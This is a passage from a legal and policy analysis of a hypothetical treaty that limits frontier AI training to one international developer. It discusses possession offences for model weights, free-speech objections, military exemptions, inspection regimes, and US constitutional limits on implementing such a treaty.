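4. "Unauthorized model" includes edited copies, and any copy of the international developer's weights that someone holds without its permission. It does not include models published before the government introduced this bill.
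5. The police, authorised researchers, and people who keep a copy only to report a crime commit no offence.

Under clause 1 the prosecution must prove knowledge or recklessness, and under clause 2 it must prove knowledge. Britain's offence instead requires the defendant to prove that he did not know what he had and had no cause to suspect it. That burden is harsh for model weights, because a small firm may download an illegal model that has been given a false name and be unable to check how much computation was used to train it. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Smith v. California* (1959) that a state could not convict a bookseller over an obscene book without showing that he knew what was in it. If weights count as speech, the same rule would protect people who distribute them.

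Clause 3 follows the British rule for hosts. Section 72 also protects internet companies that only transmit a file or store it briefly on the way. After a site removed one copy, others would soon appear under new names, so the national authority should be able to require large hosts to compare new uploads with the reference copy. This is practical for models, which are much larger and rarer than photographs. The authority could also use the site's download records to write to people who already had the file, which would start their 30 days. It should not use those records to prosecute anyone who then deleted the file.

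The British Act lets a minister permit organisations to possess banned image generators for testing. Members of the example treaty could do the same for university and government laboratories, since Article 1 reserves training to the international developer but does not cover the study of finished models.

People who want to give up a copy need more protection than the British Act provides. It has a defence for someone who received a tool without asking for it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, but not for someone who downloaded it deliberately and later changed their mind. When the American government banned bump stocks, devices that make rifles fire faster, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. The Supreme Court overturned that ban in 2024, but only because the agency that issued it had misread the statute. Owners of model weights should delete the file and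 sign a statement, because sending a copy to the police would not remove the original.

### Models published before the treaty

Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4×10^24 FLOP to train and gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about 5×10^24. Both are above the example treaty's limit, and anyone can download them. Without the exemption in clause 4, a law against possessing unauthorized models would make everyone with a copy a criminal on the day the treaty listed the models.

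File fingerprints are more useful for proving that a model is exempt. Before the law took effect, the national authority could record the fingerprints of published models above the limit. Anyone whose file matched would be safe from prosecution, and people with edited copies could rely on an expert's comparison with the original. Exempting only models published before the bill was introduced would stop companies from rushing out new ones while parliament debated.

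Suppose the treaty takes effect in 2028 and the company outside it trains its illegal model in 2029. A student who downloaded DeepSeek-R1 in 2026 can keep it, run it and give it to friends. If she also downloads the 2029 model for her thesis, she commits no offence at first. Once she learns that the treaty body has listed the model, she has 30 days to delete it or get permission to study it. She would not be guilty of keeping a copy she had forgotten on an old backup drive, because clause 2 applies only to people who knowingly keep one.

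A hosting site might have the 2029 model in its original form and in hundreds of edited versions. It commits no offence until it learns about them, and then it has to remove them. If it removes the original but ignores the authority's list of edited versions, it commits the offence. A site in a country outside the treaty can ignore the authority's notice. Treaty members would then be left to order internet providers to block the site, and many users could get around the block.

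An insurance company in Lyon could keep selling a claims assistant based on gpt-oss-120B. If it switched to a foreign service that secretly ran the 2029 model, it would be running that model in the course of business even though it never had a copy. Whether it was guilty would depend on what it knew or ignored. Companies like this would start asking suppliers for written proof of where their models came from.

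An exemption for existing models is safe only while none of them is very dangerous. Scher and colleagues point out that if a model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, which would be more invasive. Clause 4 should therefore let the treaty body list an existing model after finding a specific danger in it. The longer governments take to agree on a treaty, the more capable the exempt models will be.

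### Whether weights and training are protected speech

Opponents in the United States would argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents Congress from banning the publication of weights. They would start with cases in which courts treated computer code as speech. Export rules required Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, to get a licence to publish an encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court held that the rules violated the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

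These rulings have limited value as precedent. The court withdrew the *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also stressed that they were not protecting all software. The Supreme Court has never decided whether computer code is speech.

The argument then depends on weights being like source code. Supporters can say that weights contain information, that researchers study them to learn how a model works, and that in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) an appeals court protected even code in a form meant for machines. But no person writes weights, and hardly anyone learns anything by reading billions of numbers. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI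 over a teenager's death, declined at that early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. Weights are a harder case than chatbot output, because people actually read the output.

Even if weights are speech, a ban could be constitutional if it targets what they do. In *Corley*, a magazine publisher who had posted a program that unlocked DVDs lost because the law he had broken targeted the program's function, not any idea it expressed. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. The more recent *TikTok v. Garland* (2025) is closer to a weights offence. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that forbade app stores and hosting companies to carry TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that free speech rules applied, and held that the government's concern about China collecting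 users' data was enough to justify the law.

Opponents would reply that a ban on weights is too broad, because most people who download a model do nothing harmful with it, and the government could punish harmful uses instead. That is a good argument against banning possession of DeepSeek-R1, but a weaker one for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because punishment would come too late. Possession is also harder to ban than distribution. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) the Supreme Court protected a man who kept obscene films at home, although it later let states ban private possession of child abuse images because of the harm to children. To ban possession of weights, the government would need evidence that private copies were dangerous too.

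A licensing system for researchers could let officials refuse or delay a licence almost as they liked, which is what the judges objected to in *Bernstein*. Researchers who apply to hold a listed model should therefore get a decision by a fixed date, under published criteria, and be able to appeal to a court.

Files for 3D-printed guns pose a danger more like that of model weights, since they let people make something harmful. In 2013 the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to remove such files from the internet. The company sued, and in 2016 an appeals court refused to block the government while the case continued, mainly because of the risk to national security. The court did not decide whether the files were speech. The government settled in 2018, and several states then sued to keep the files offline. New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone without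 a gun manufacturer's licence, and the company spent years challenging that law.

The free speech argument against a training ban is different, because a training run communicates nothing to anyone while it is going on. Opponents would cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court said that creating information is speech, and would argue that the government cannot protect a newspaper's right to publish while banning its printing press. Supporters would answer that training is an industrial process. The limit of 10^24 FLOP applies whatever the model will say, just as a limit on a factory's electricity use applies whatever the factory makes.

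A ban that covers everyone would be easier to defend against a free speech challenge than a monopoly. If training produces speech, the example treaty lets one organisation speak through frontier models and stops its competitors from doing so, and American courts are suspicious of laws that favour some speakers over others. Even if the government argued that it chose the international developer for safety and not for its opinions, the developer would still decide how the only new frontier models answered questions about politics, religion or its own monopoly. Congress could make the law easier to defend by requiring the developer to give outside companies and researchers access on equal terms.

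### What the offences could achieve once copies are widespread

No government could retrieve every copy of a popular model. People downloaded Defense Distributed's pistol files about 100,000 times in two days before the State Department stepped in, and copies stayed on other websites afterwards. The DVD decryption program from the *Corley* case remained easy to find. The gpt-oss-120B file fits on a cheap memory stick.

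The chip register would not find private users either. A single H100 can run gpt-oss-120B, and DeepSeek-R1 needs about nine, judging by its size, but the register in Article 3 starts at 16. Police could find a private copy only by searching someone's computer, usually after arresting them for something else. A possession offence would therefore catch few people, and prosecutors might use it selectively against people they already disliked. But it would let police seize a copy from a suspect before he used it in an attack, so clause 2 keeps a narrow version of it.

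The law is much easier to enforce against hosts and companies. When the TikTok law took effect in January 2025, Apple and Google immediately removed the app from their American stores. They restored it the following month, after the Trump administration assured them they would not face penalties. This suggests that large companies will obey a clear rule within hours, but only if they expect the government to enforce it.

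A company serving millions of people with an illegal model would need thousands of chips, advertising and a way to take payments. Banks, cloud providers and business customers would drop it to avoid prosecution. Losing the lawful market would also discourage some developers outside the treaty from spending tens of millions of dollars on a forbidden training run. It would not deter a government that wanted a model for its own use, or a terrorist who needed only one copy.

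## Whether governments and armed forces are bound by their own bans

A government that trained a forbidden model for its own use might not break any law of its own. Criminal statutes mostly address people and companies, and states rarely prosecute themselves. Self-exemption is any arrangement that leaves a state or its armed forces free to do what the state forbids to everyone else. It takes four main forms:

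- The international rule covers only private actors, as Resolution 1540 does.
- The national statute leaves out defence. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI both do this.
- The statute binds the state, but no court can punish the state for breaking it.
- The head of government may turn inspectors away.

The text of the example treaty has none of these gaps. Article 1 allows only the international developer to train above 10^24 FLOP, and Article 3 covers every large cluster on a member's territory, including those on army bases. But members could reintroduce exemptions in their own statutes.

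### An American president's power to refuse inspectors

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any civilian or military site in another member's territory. The inspected state has no right to refuse. But Section 307 of the American implementing Act lets the president refuse an inspection of any facility in the United States if he determines that it "may pose a threat to the national security interests" of the country. A clause like this, which frees a state from a rule when it invokes its security or defence, is called a national security exception.

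The Senate passed the clause by voice vote on 23 May 1997, less than a month after 74 senators had voted to approve the Convention. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997* (1997), Senator Joe Biden supported the bill but objected to the clause. He said that refusing a properly authorised inspection would, with few exceptions, violate the Convention. He also thought the clause would do harm even if no president ever used it, because other countries, most likely China, would copy it. Orrin Hatch, who had negotiated the bill, said the bill served national security but did not mention the clause. Biden hoped to change the clause before the bill became law, but the U.S. Code contains the wording he objected to.

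Section 307 does not require the president to produce evidence, offer the inspectors an alternative or reconsider after a fixed time. The 1997 bill required an annual report to Congress on inspections that other countries had disrupted, but it did not list the president's own refusals among the report's required contents.

*Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, made Biden's argument in more practical terms, warning that other countries would use American exemptions as an excuse to refuse a challenge inspection requested by the United States. The prediction is largely untested, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years. The US Army did let OPCW inspectors watch it destroy its chemical weapons, which it finished doing in 2023. So section 307 did not keep inspectors out of military sites in general,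 but the Army was giving those weapons up and had little left to hide.

A similar clause would do more damage to the example treaty. A forbidden training run can take little more than a day, so even a short refusal could last for the whole run. If a legislature insisted on such a clause, it could at least require the president to notify the treaty body in writing, shut the cluster down until the dispute ended and offer other evidence within a week.

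### Britain's Crown clause

In British law, an Act binds the Crown, which includes government ministries and the armed forces, only by express words or clear implication. Paul Black, a prisoner in England, wanted the ban on smoking in enclosed public places enforced in his state-run prison. In *Secretary of State for Justice v Paul Black*, the Court of Appeal held that the ban did not bind the Crown, and the Supreme Court agreed in 2017. Another part of the same Act, on controlled drugs, expressly bound the Crown, which made it harder to argue that Parliament had left the Crown out of the smoking ban by mistake. An AI statute that did not mention the Crown would therefore probably not apply to the Ministry of Defence.

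Section 37 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* avoids this problem. The Act binds the Crown. The Crown cannot be guilty of a crime under it, but a judge can declare the Crown's conduct unlawful if someone with an interest in the matter applies. The Act still applies to public servants as it does to everyone else, so a government chemist who made sarin for use as a weapon could go to prison for life, even if the ministry had ordered it.

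A declaration can have practical effect, since British governments normally obey the courts and an official who knows that an order is unlawful has grounds to refuse it. But somebody outside the ministry first has to find out about the breach. Prosecuting the chemist would also need the consent of the Attorney General, who is a member of the government.

### Who regulates American nuclear weapons work

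The United States divides nuclear regulation by purpose. In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both built weapons and licensed power stations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over civilian licensing, and weapons production went to what is now the Department of Energy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not license warhead factories or Navy submarine reactors. The Energy Department mostly sets and enforces its own safety rules at the weapons plants.

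This left the weapons plants without an independent check for years, and several, including Hanford, contaminated the land around them. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose staff can enter weapons plants and publish recommendations. The Energy Secretary must respond to the recommendations but can reject them.

The line between civilian and military work is less strict for private companies. Two of them, in Virginia and Tennessee, make fuel for the Navy's reactors under licences from the civilian regulator, whose inspectors have the necessary security clearances. An AI statute could treat defence contractors the same way, so that a company training models for the army would remain under the national authority, whatever its contract with the state.

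### The argument for binding armies, and the argument against

Supporters of a monopoly argue that national bans should cover armed forces because the treaty is meant to allow only one developer, and a model that nobody can control is dangerous whoever trained it. They add that armies have the money, guarded sites and legal secrecy to train a frontier model without telling anyone, and a motive to do so, because they fear that a rival is doing the same. If the law exempted them, any rich army could become a frontier developer, and there would be no real monopoly.

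The second step is open to some doubt. An army may guard its weights better than a company would, and it has no customers to please. But it would train models for tasks such as cyberattack, and few outsiders could check its work.

History supports the claim about secrecy. The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a huge secret germ-weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Scher and Thiergart design their checks on AI agreements assuming that well-resourced governments will be the ones trying to cheat. They prefer keeping track of chips to searching for hidden data centres, because the data centres may be hard to detect. This is a planning assumption, though, and private companies currently do most frontier training.

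Supporters of a military exemption answer that no major power would join without one. Section 307 is evidence for this, because the Senate added a way out even to a ban on weapons the United States had already decided to destroy. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, and almost every other country still joined it. Donald Trump's rejection of any "globalist regulation" of AI, quoted by VOA, suggests that the current American government would refuse a treaty even with an exemption.

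Major powers have sometimes accepted limits on their own forces. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles and let each other's inspectors check. All five permanent members of the Security Council have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no exception for armies. However, chemical weapons had limited value to these countries, and the missile treaty gave each side something it wanted from the other. Even so, the United States and Russia both missed the Convention's final deadline of April 2012 for destroying their chemical weapons (Koplow 2013). Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, and the other members had no way to force either of them to comply.

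A treaty that exempted a few armies would still have some value. If each developer carried an annual risk of 2%, an invented figure, the combined risk from the international developer and two armies would be 5.9%, still well below that from five companies. The bigger problem is that the two armies would be racing each other, which a single developer was supposed to prevent. A treaty with this exemption would limit companies, which may be worth doing, but its advocates should not present it as a monopoly.

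### A defence ministry's classified cluster

Suppose Britain has joined the example treaty and made frontier training a crime. The Ministry of Defence then installs 10,000 H100s, which cost roughly $300 million, on a secure base and trains a model with 10^25 FLOP, ten times the limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, the run takes about 12 days. The chips draw 7 megawatts and the whole site perhaps twice that, a power demand that may not stand out on a large base.

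Britain would be in breach before the training started, because Article 3 required it to register the cluster. The officials who keep the register might not know this, but several dozen engineers and other officials would, as would the chip supplier. If chip makers had to report their sales, another government could notice that they had sold 10,000 more chips in Britain than the register listed. An engineer who told a newspaper or the treaty body could go to prison under the Official Secrets Act 1989, which has no public interest defence. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective for checking compliance with many kinds of agreement. They would work here only if the implementing law let public servants report violations to the treaty body.

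Whether anyone could prosecute depends on the statute. If it did not mention the Crown, the ministry would probably have committed no offence. With a clause like section 37, the police could investigate the officials who ordered the run, but the government could still block the case if a prosecution required the Attorney General's consent. A judge could declare the run unlawful, and British courts can hear secret evidence in closed session. In the United States, the prosecutors would work for the president who had approved the run, and he could pardon everyone involved.

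Suppose Japan suspects what is happening. Article 4 obliges Britain to admit the treaty body's inspectors but gives Japan no right to demand a visit. The treaty would need something like the Convention's challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours.

Governments might not use such a right even when they have it. In April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired missiles at Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) examines why the United States did not request a challenge inspection if it knew enough about the sites to bomb them. One possible reason is that a request must include evidence, which can expose spies.

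Japan would have the same worry and very little time. If it took two weeks to decide, inspectors would find 10,000 chips in lawful use and would have to rely on logs that the ministry controlled. Japan could then protest, impose sanctions or start training its own model, which would end the monopoly.

### Four compromises

Armies might accept some limits that stop short of full inspection. Most of the proposals would have made the British run more difficult, but none would have ruled it out.

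The mildest option is to require governments to declare military sites without opening them to inspection. Britain, for example, would report that its defence ministry had 10,000 chips on a named base but would not let foreign inspectors into the building. The United States does less than this for its nuclear industry. Its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, in force since 1980, covers civilian plants and excludes activities of direct national security significance. Under a declaration rule, any undeclared chip would be evidence of a breach, but the ministry could still carry out a banned training run on the chips it had declared.

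Inspectors with security clearance could enter classified sites, but the state that grants the clearance would then be choosing its own inspectors. American law on chemical weapons comes close to this. The Senate's bill let the president object to individual inspectors and barred courts from reviewing his decision. An independent national inspectorate, like the safety board for nuclear weapons plants, would be useful to the British Parliament, but other countries, such as Japan, would still have to rely on Britain's word that it was obeying the ban.

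A better approach is to show inspectors only the size of training runs. The New START treaty is a good precedent. Until 2020, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's missile bases up to 18 times a year under the treaty, and the host could cover the warheads so that visitors could count them without seeing their design. Counting past computation is harder than counting objects. A cluster of 10,000 H100s can reach the limit in 28 unexplained hours, so inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of its time in a 30-day month. Unexplained hours would also add up from month to month, because engineers can stop a run and restart it from saved weights.

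Scher and Thiergart describe equipment that might do this without exposing secrets. A secure processor beside each AI chip would compare the chip's memory with the job the owner had declared, or control which other chips it could connect to. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. In 2024 they thought one version could be ready in under two years and that engineers could fit it to existing chips. But they warned that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed still needed years of research, and that many of the checks for large training runs would be hard to secure against deliberate cheating.

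The last compromise is to let armies use the international developer's models but not train their own. This would be fairly close to present practice. The Pentagon has given its 3 million staff access to a platform with adapted versions of ChatGPT and Grok, alongside Google's Gemini, and 1.7 million of them use it, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Inspectors could fairly easily check that an army was not training models if it kept its chips in small groups with slow links between them, since sixteen H100s can run a model as large as DeepSeek-R1 but cannot train one in any useful time. But larger models would need larger groups, and methods for training over slow links are improving.

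Binding armed forces to the ban is difficult because they would then depend on a single developer. According to TechRadar, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a decision since overturned. By September 2026 the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other suppliers, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Under a monopoly there would be no other supplier. If the international developer's board, which would include rival governments, refused a military use, the army could accept the decision or build its own model. If the developer ran the models on its own servers, it would also learn a good deal about military plans, and if it handed over the weights, it would lose control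 of the models.

### What governments say about military AI

Some governments have already openly paid for training above the example treaty's limit. Falcon 180B, which a state research institute in Abu Dhabi released in 2023, took about 4×10^24 FLOP by the usual estimate from its size and training text. Apertus, which Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre released in 2025, took about 6×10^24 FLOP. A ban limited to private companies would have allowed both projects, neither of which was military.

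In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. A year later, Trump ordered the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, to build a computing platform for training scientific AI models. The same machines could train a general-purpose frontier model, though the order did not call for one.

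The United States and China have come closest to a common position on how armies use AI. Trump and Xi reached an unwritten agreement in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave two versions of its scope on CNBC on 20 November 2026, the day after the meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. At one point he said it applied to "any military decisions" that AI makes, and at another only to launching a "major military operation". The narrower version would let a machine choose an individual target once a battle had begun.

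In the Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations on* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side had explained how the agreement would work more than a week after the meeting. Joe Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that one in writing.

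Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions belong to humans, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Even with such limits, the agreement would cover the use of AI but not its training. The defence ministry with 10,000 chips could comply by having an officer approve each attack.

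## Treaty power and constitutional limits in the United States

Trump did not need anyone's approval for his unwritten understanding with Xi on military AI because it imposed no obligations on American companies. The example treaty would make American engineers liable to prison, shut down part of a large industry, and let a foreign body change a limit enforced by criminal penalties. These measures would require an act of Congress, and courts could still strike down parts of it.

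### Three ways to join

| Form | Who approves it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty under Article II of the Constitution | Two thirds of the senators present | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Both houses, by ordinary statute | North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) |
| Sole executive agreement | The president alone | Paris Agreement on climate change |

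A treaty needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. An agreement approved by statute needs a majority in the House and usually 60 votes in the Senate, because senators can block most bills by refusing to end debate. NAFTA passed the Senate in 1993 with 61 votes, too few for a treaty. Saito (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, discusses a paper on the choice between these forms for tax agreements and notes that the United States has not ratified a major new tax treaty in over a decade.

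A sole executive agreement could implement very little of the example treaty. The president could promise that federal laboratories would stay below 10^24 FLOP, because he directs them, and he could share information with other governments. He could not bind Meta or a university. An arms control statute limits even the promise about federal laboratories, because it requires a treaty or further legislation before the government agrees to limit its armed forces in a militarily significant way.

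A congressional-executive agreement, which both houses approve, looks the most practical. Article 2 of the example treaty requires a criminal statute, so the treaty route would need the votes of 67 senators and then a separate bill passed by both houses. The Chemical Weapons Convention took that route, and the statute came 18 months after ratification. With a congressional-executive agreement, a single bill could approve the text and create the offences, as the NAFTA bill approved that agreement and changed American law to fit it. Congress has also approved an arms control agreement by joint resolution, the 1972 interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

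Senators who value their chamber's special role in treaties would resist approving the agreement by statute instead. The statute would also have to rest on one of the powers that the Constitution lists for Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, whereas a treaty may give Congress power that it would otherwise lack.

### Why Congress has to legislate

Texas police arrested José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, for murder and did not tell him that he could contact his consulate, as a treaty required. A Texas court sentenced him to death. In 2004 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the United States had violated the treaty in the cases of 51 Mexicans, including Medellín, and that American courts had to reconsider their convictions and sentences. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the U.S. Supreme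 Court held that neither the international judgment nor the president's order bound Texas, which executed Medellín a few months later.

The case depended on the wording of the UN Charter, in which each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise that Congress and the president would act later, so judges could not enforce it as law. Only Congress can turn such a promise into domestic law. The president cannot do so by order, but he may use his existing lawful powers to meet the obligation.

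Article 2 of the example treaty is the same kind of promise. If the Senate approved Article 1 on the understanding that courts would apply it directly, a judge could order a company to stop a training run. The judge still could not send anyone to prison for violating it, because federal courts have refused since 1812 to punish conduct that Congress has not made criminal.

A president might try to bypass Congress by claiming the necessary power under an old statute. In *Governing AI R&D*, a study of how American courts would treat AI licensing, Mark and Scher (2025) expect this to fail under the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan to shift electricity generation from coal to gas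 and renewables, because the Clean Air Act did not clearly allow it. The doctrine would probably apply to AI too, since private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024 and no federal agency has specific authority over what AI models can do.

The obvious statute to use is the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in 2023 to demand reports from AI developers. Mark and Scher argue that Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, so using it to stop production would reverse its purpose. They discuss licences and do not consider a monopoly, but a ban on a whole line of business would raise an even bigger legal question. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, a later version of the same work, warns that the subject is outside the team's expertise and that the analysis is a starting point.

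The executive branch has acted ahead of legislation. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, told the security agencies to build a secret test of AI models' hacking ability and to design a framework through which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks the government had used the framework to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this practice de facto licensing and wants Congress to replace it with a statute that includes judicial review. Companies that cooperate have no reason to sue, so these arrangements are poor evidence of what a court would let a president impose on an unwilling company.

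### Whether Congress has the power to ban frontier training

Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds in 1913, but two federal courts held that it had no power to do so. The United States then signed a treaty to protect the birds with Britain, which acted for Canada, and Congress passed a new statute to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop federal enforcement and lost in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if a treaty is valid, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that puts it into effect.

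Holmes's sentence was challenged in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist who learned that her husband had fathered a child with her friend. Bond took an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another chemical online, and over several months put them on the friend's car door, letterbox and doorknob. The friend got a minor thumb burn, which she treated with water. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, the American chemical weapons offence, and a judge sentenced her to six years in prison.

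In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court voted to overturn Bond's conviction, but for different reasons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014), a literal reading of section 229 covered her conduct. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, declined to read it literally. He reasoned that states normally prosecute assaults, so courts should not assume that Congress meant to take over that work unless the statute clearly says so. He wrote that the fight against chemical warfare did not require the federal government to "reach into the kitchen cupboard". This reading let him avoid deciding whether *Holland* was right.

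Three justices thought the statute did cover Bond and that Congress had therefore exceeded its power. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, argued that Congress may pass laws to help the president make treaties but gets no extra power to carry them out. Thomas, with Scalia and largely with Justice Alito, wrote that treaties may deal only with matters between nations and cannot regulate purely domestic affairs. A reply to Scalia in the online law journal Just Security traces his theory to a 2005 proposal by Nicholas Rosenkranz, a law professor who later worked on the case for the libertarian Cato Institute, and says the theory conflicts with *Holland* and with a unanimous 1901 decision.

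A statute on frontier training would have a much better chance in court than the prosecution of Bond did. The example treaty is about data centres with thousands of chips, whereas the Convention's negotiators had nothing like Bond's doorknob in mind. An AI system that nobody could control would also endanger other countries, which should satisfy Thomas, although a sceptical judge could answer that a building in Ohio is a domestic affair. Congress should still say plainly which small cases it means to cover. If the statute were vague, a student who adapts a published model with 10^18 FLOP might escape liability under *Bond*, but she would need legal advice to know where she stood.

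Congress probably doesn't need the treaty power to restrict frontier AI development, because the Constitution already lets it regulate commerce among the states. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) shows how far the commerce power extends. Two Californian patients used cannabis on medical advice, as state law allowed, and neither sold any. Federal agents destroyed six plants that one of them had grown at home. The Supreme Court upheld the federal ban six to three, because Congress could reasonably believe that home-grown cannabis, taken as a whole, would affect the national market it was trying to suppress. A frontier training run is more clearly tied to interstate commerce, since it uses imported chips, power from an interstate grid and often rented machines in several states, and the finished model usually goes on sale nationwide.

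The best objection to regulating frontier AI under the commerce power relies on *United States v. Lopez* (1995), in which the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. If a charity trained a model on its own computers and gave it away, its lawyers would argue that this is research, and that Congress is trying to prevent a catastrophe, not regulate a market. The argument is respectable but should lose, because a free model competes with paid ones, much as home-grown cannabis displaces bought cannabis, and a frontier training run is a large purchase of computing whatever its purpose. Congress may also use the commerce power for moral or safety reasons, as it did when it banned racial discrimination in hotels.

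Conduct abroad is harder to regulate. Courts disagree about how far the foreign commerce power reaches Americans overseas, such as one who volunteers, unpaid, for a forbidden training run in a country outside the treaty. A treaty would help here. In *United States v. Park* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld charges against an American accused of abusing a child in Vietnam because the statute carried out an international agreement on protecting children. An AI statute should therefore invoke both the foreign commerce power and the treaty power. If both houses of Congress approved the agreement, instead of the Senate alone approving it as a treaty, the claim to extra power under *Holland* would be much weaker, but this would hardly matter for training on American soil.

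The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights. The constitutional rules on searches and free speech would therefore apply to the statute whichever power Congress used to pass it.

### Who may lower the threshold

Article 5 of the example treaty lets the treaty body lower the training limit. If each reduction automatically changed American criminal law, foreign officials would be deciding which acts are federal crimes. The closest court decision on this issue concerns a pesticide.

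Methyl bromide, which farmers use to kill pests in soil before planting, damages the ozone layer. In 1997 the members of the Montreal Protocol agreed that developed countries would stop making and using it by 2005, except for uses the members jointly judged critical. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for critical uses, of which 7,659 could be newly produced, and said governments should take existing stocks into account. The Environmental Protection Agency authorised the full amount of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the members' decisions bound the agency and that it should have counted the stockpile first.

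In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit ruled against the environmental group. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to act consistently with the Montreal Protocol, but the judges held that side agreements made after the Protocol's ratification were not "law" that an American court could enforce. They reasoned that otherwise Congress would have either handed lawmaking power to an international body or let the Protocol's members amend a treaty without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. They read the statute to avoid both problems, so they did not decide whether such a delegation is unconstitutional. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the holding was "precise and limited".

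The judges also described a second kind of decision, "adjustments" to the phase-out dates, which members of the Protocol can make without formal amendment. Congress has treated these differently. The Clean Air Act defines the Protocol to include adjustments that the members adopt, so Congress had accepted some future changes in advance. For methyl bromide, however, Congress tied the EPA to the timetable in effect on 21 October 1998, so a later and stricter one would not have applied in the United States without a new statute.

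More recent law on domestic delegation is fairly permissive. Telephone companies pay into a fund for rural and poor customers at a rate that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets with the help of a private administrator. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement 6–3 in June 2025, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Nondelegation Challenge To The FCC's Universal Service Fund* (2025). The decision, *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, keeps the old test, under which Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", meaning a general policy and clear boundaries. Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, suggests that the majority saw less need to tighten the test because the major questions doctrine already restrains agencies.

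The Supreme Court accepted the private administrator partly because the FCC kept the final decision, according to Supreme Court Case Tracker's *Federal Communications Commission, et al., Petitioners v. Consumers' Research, et al*. An international body that changed an American criminal limit directly would answer to no American official. Defenders of giving such changes direct effect could point to the Clean Air Act's adjustments and to the latitude that courts have sometimes allowed Congress in foreign affairs. Resting the whole ban on direct effect would still be reckless, because a defendant would challenge it in the first prosecution under a lowered limit.

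Drug law offers a safer model. When the UN's drug commission adds a substance to the treaty lists, American law requires the Attorney General to control it domestically, without the scientific findings otherwise required. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court also upheld his power to temporarily ban new drugs, with prison sentences for people who make them, because Congress had required him to find an imminent danger to public safety.

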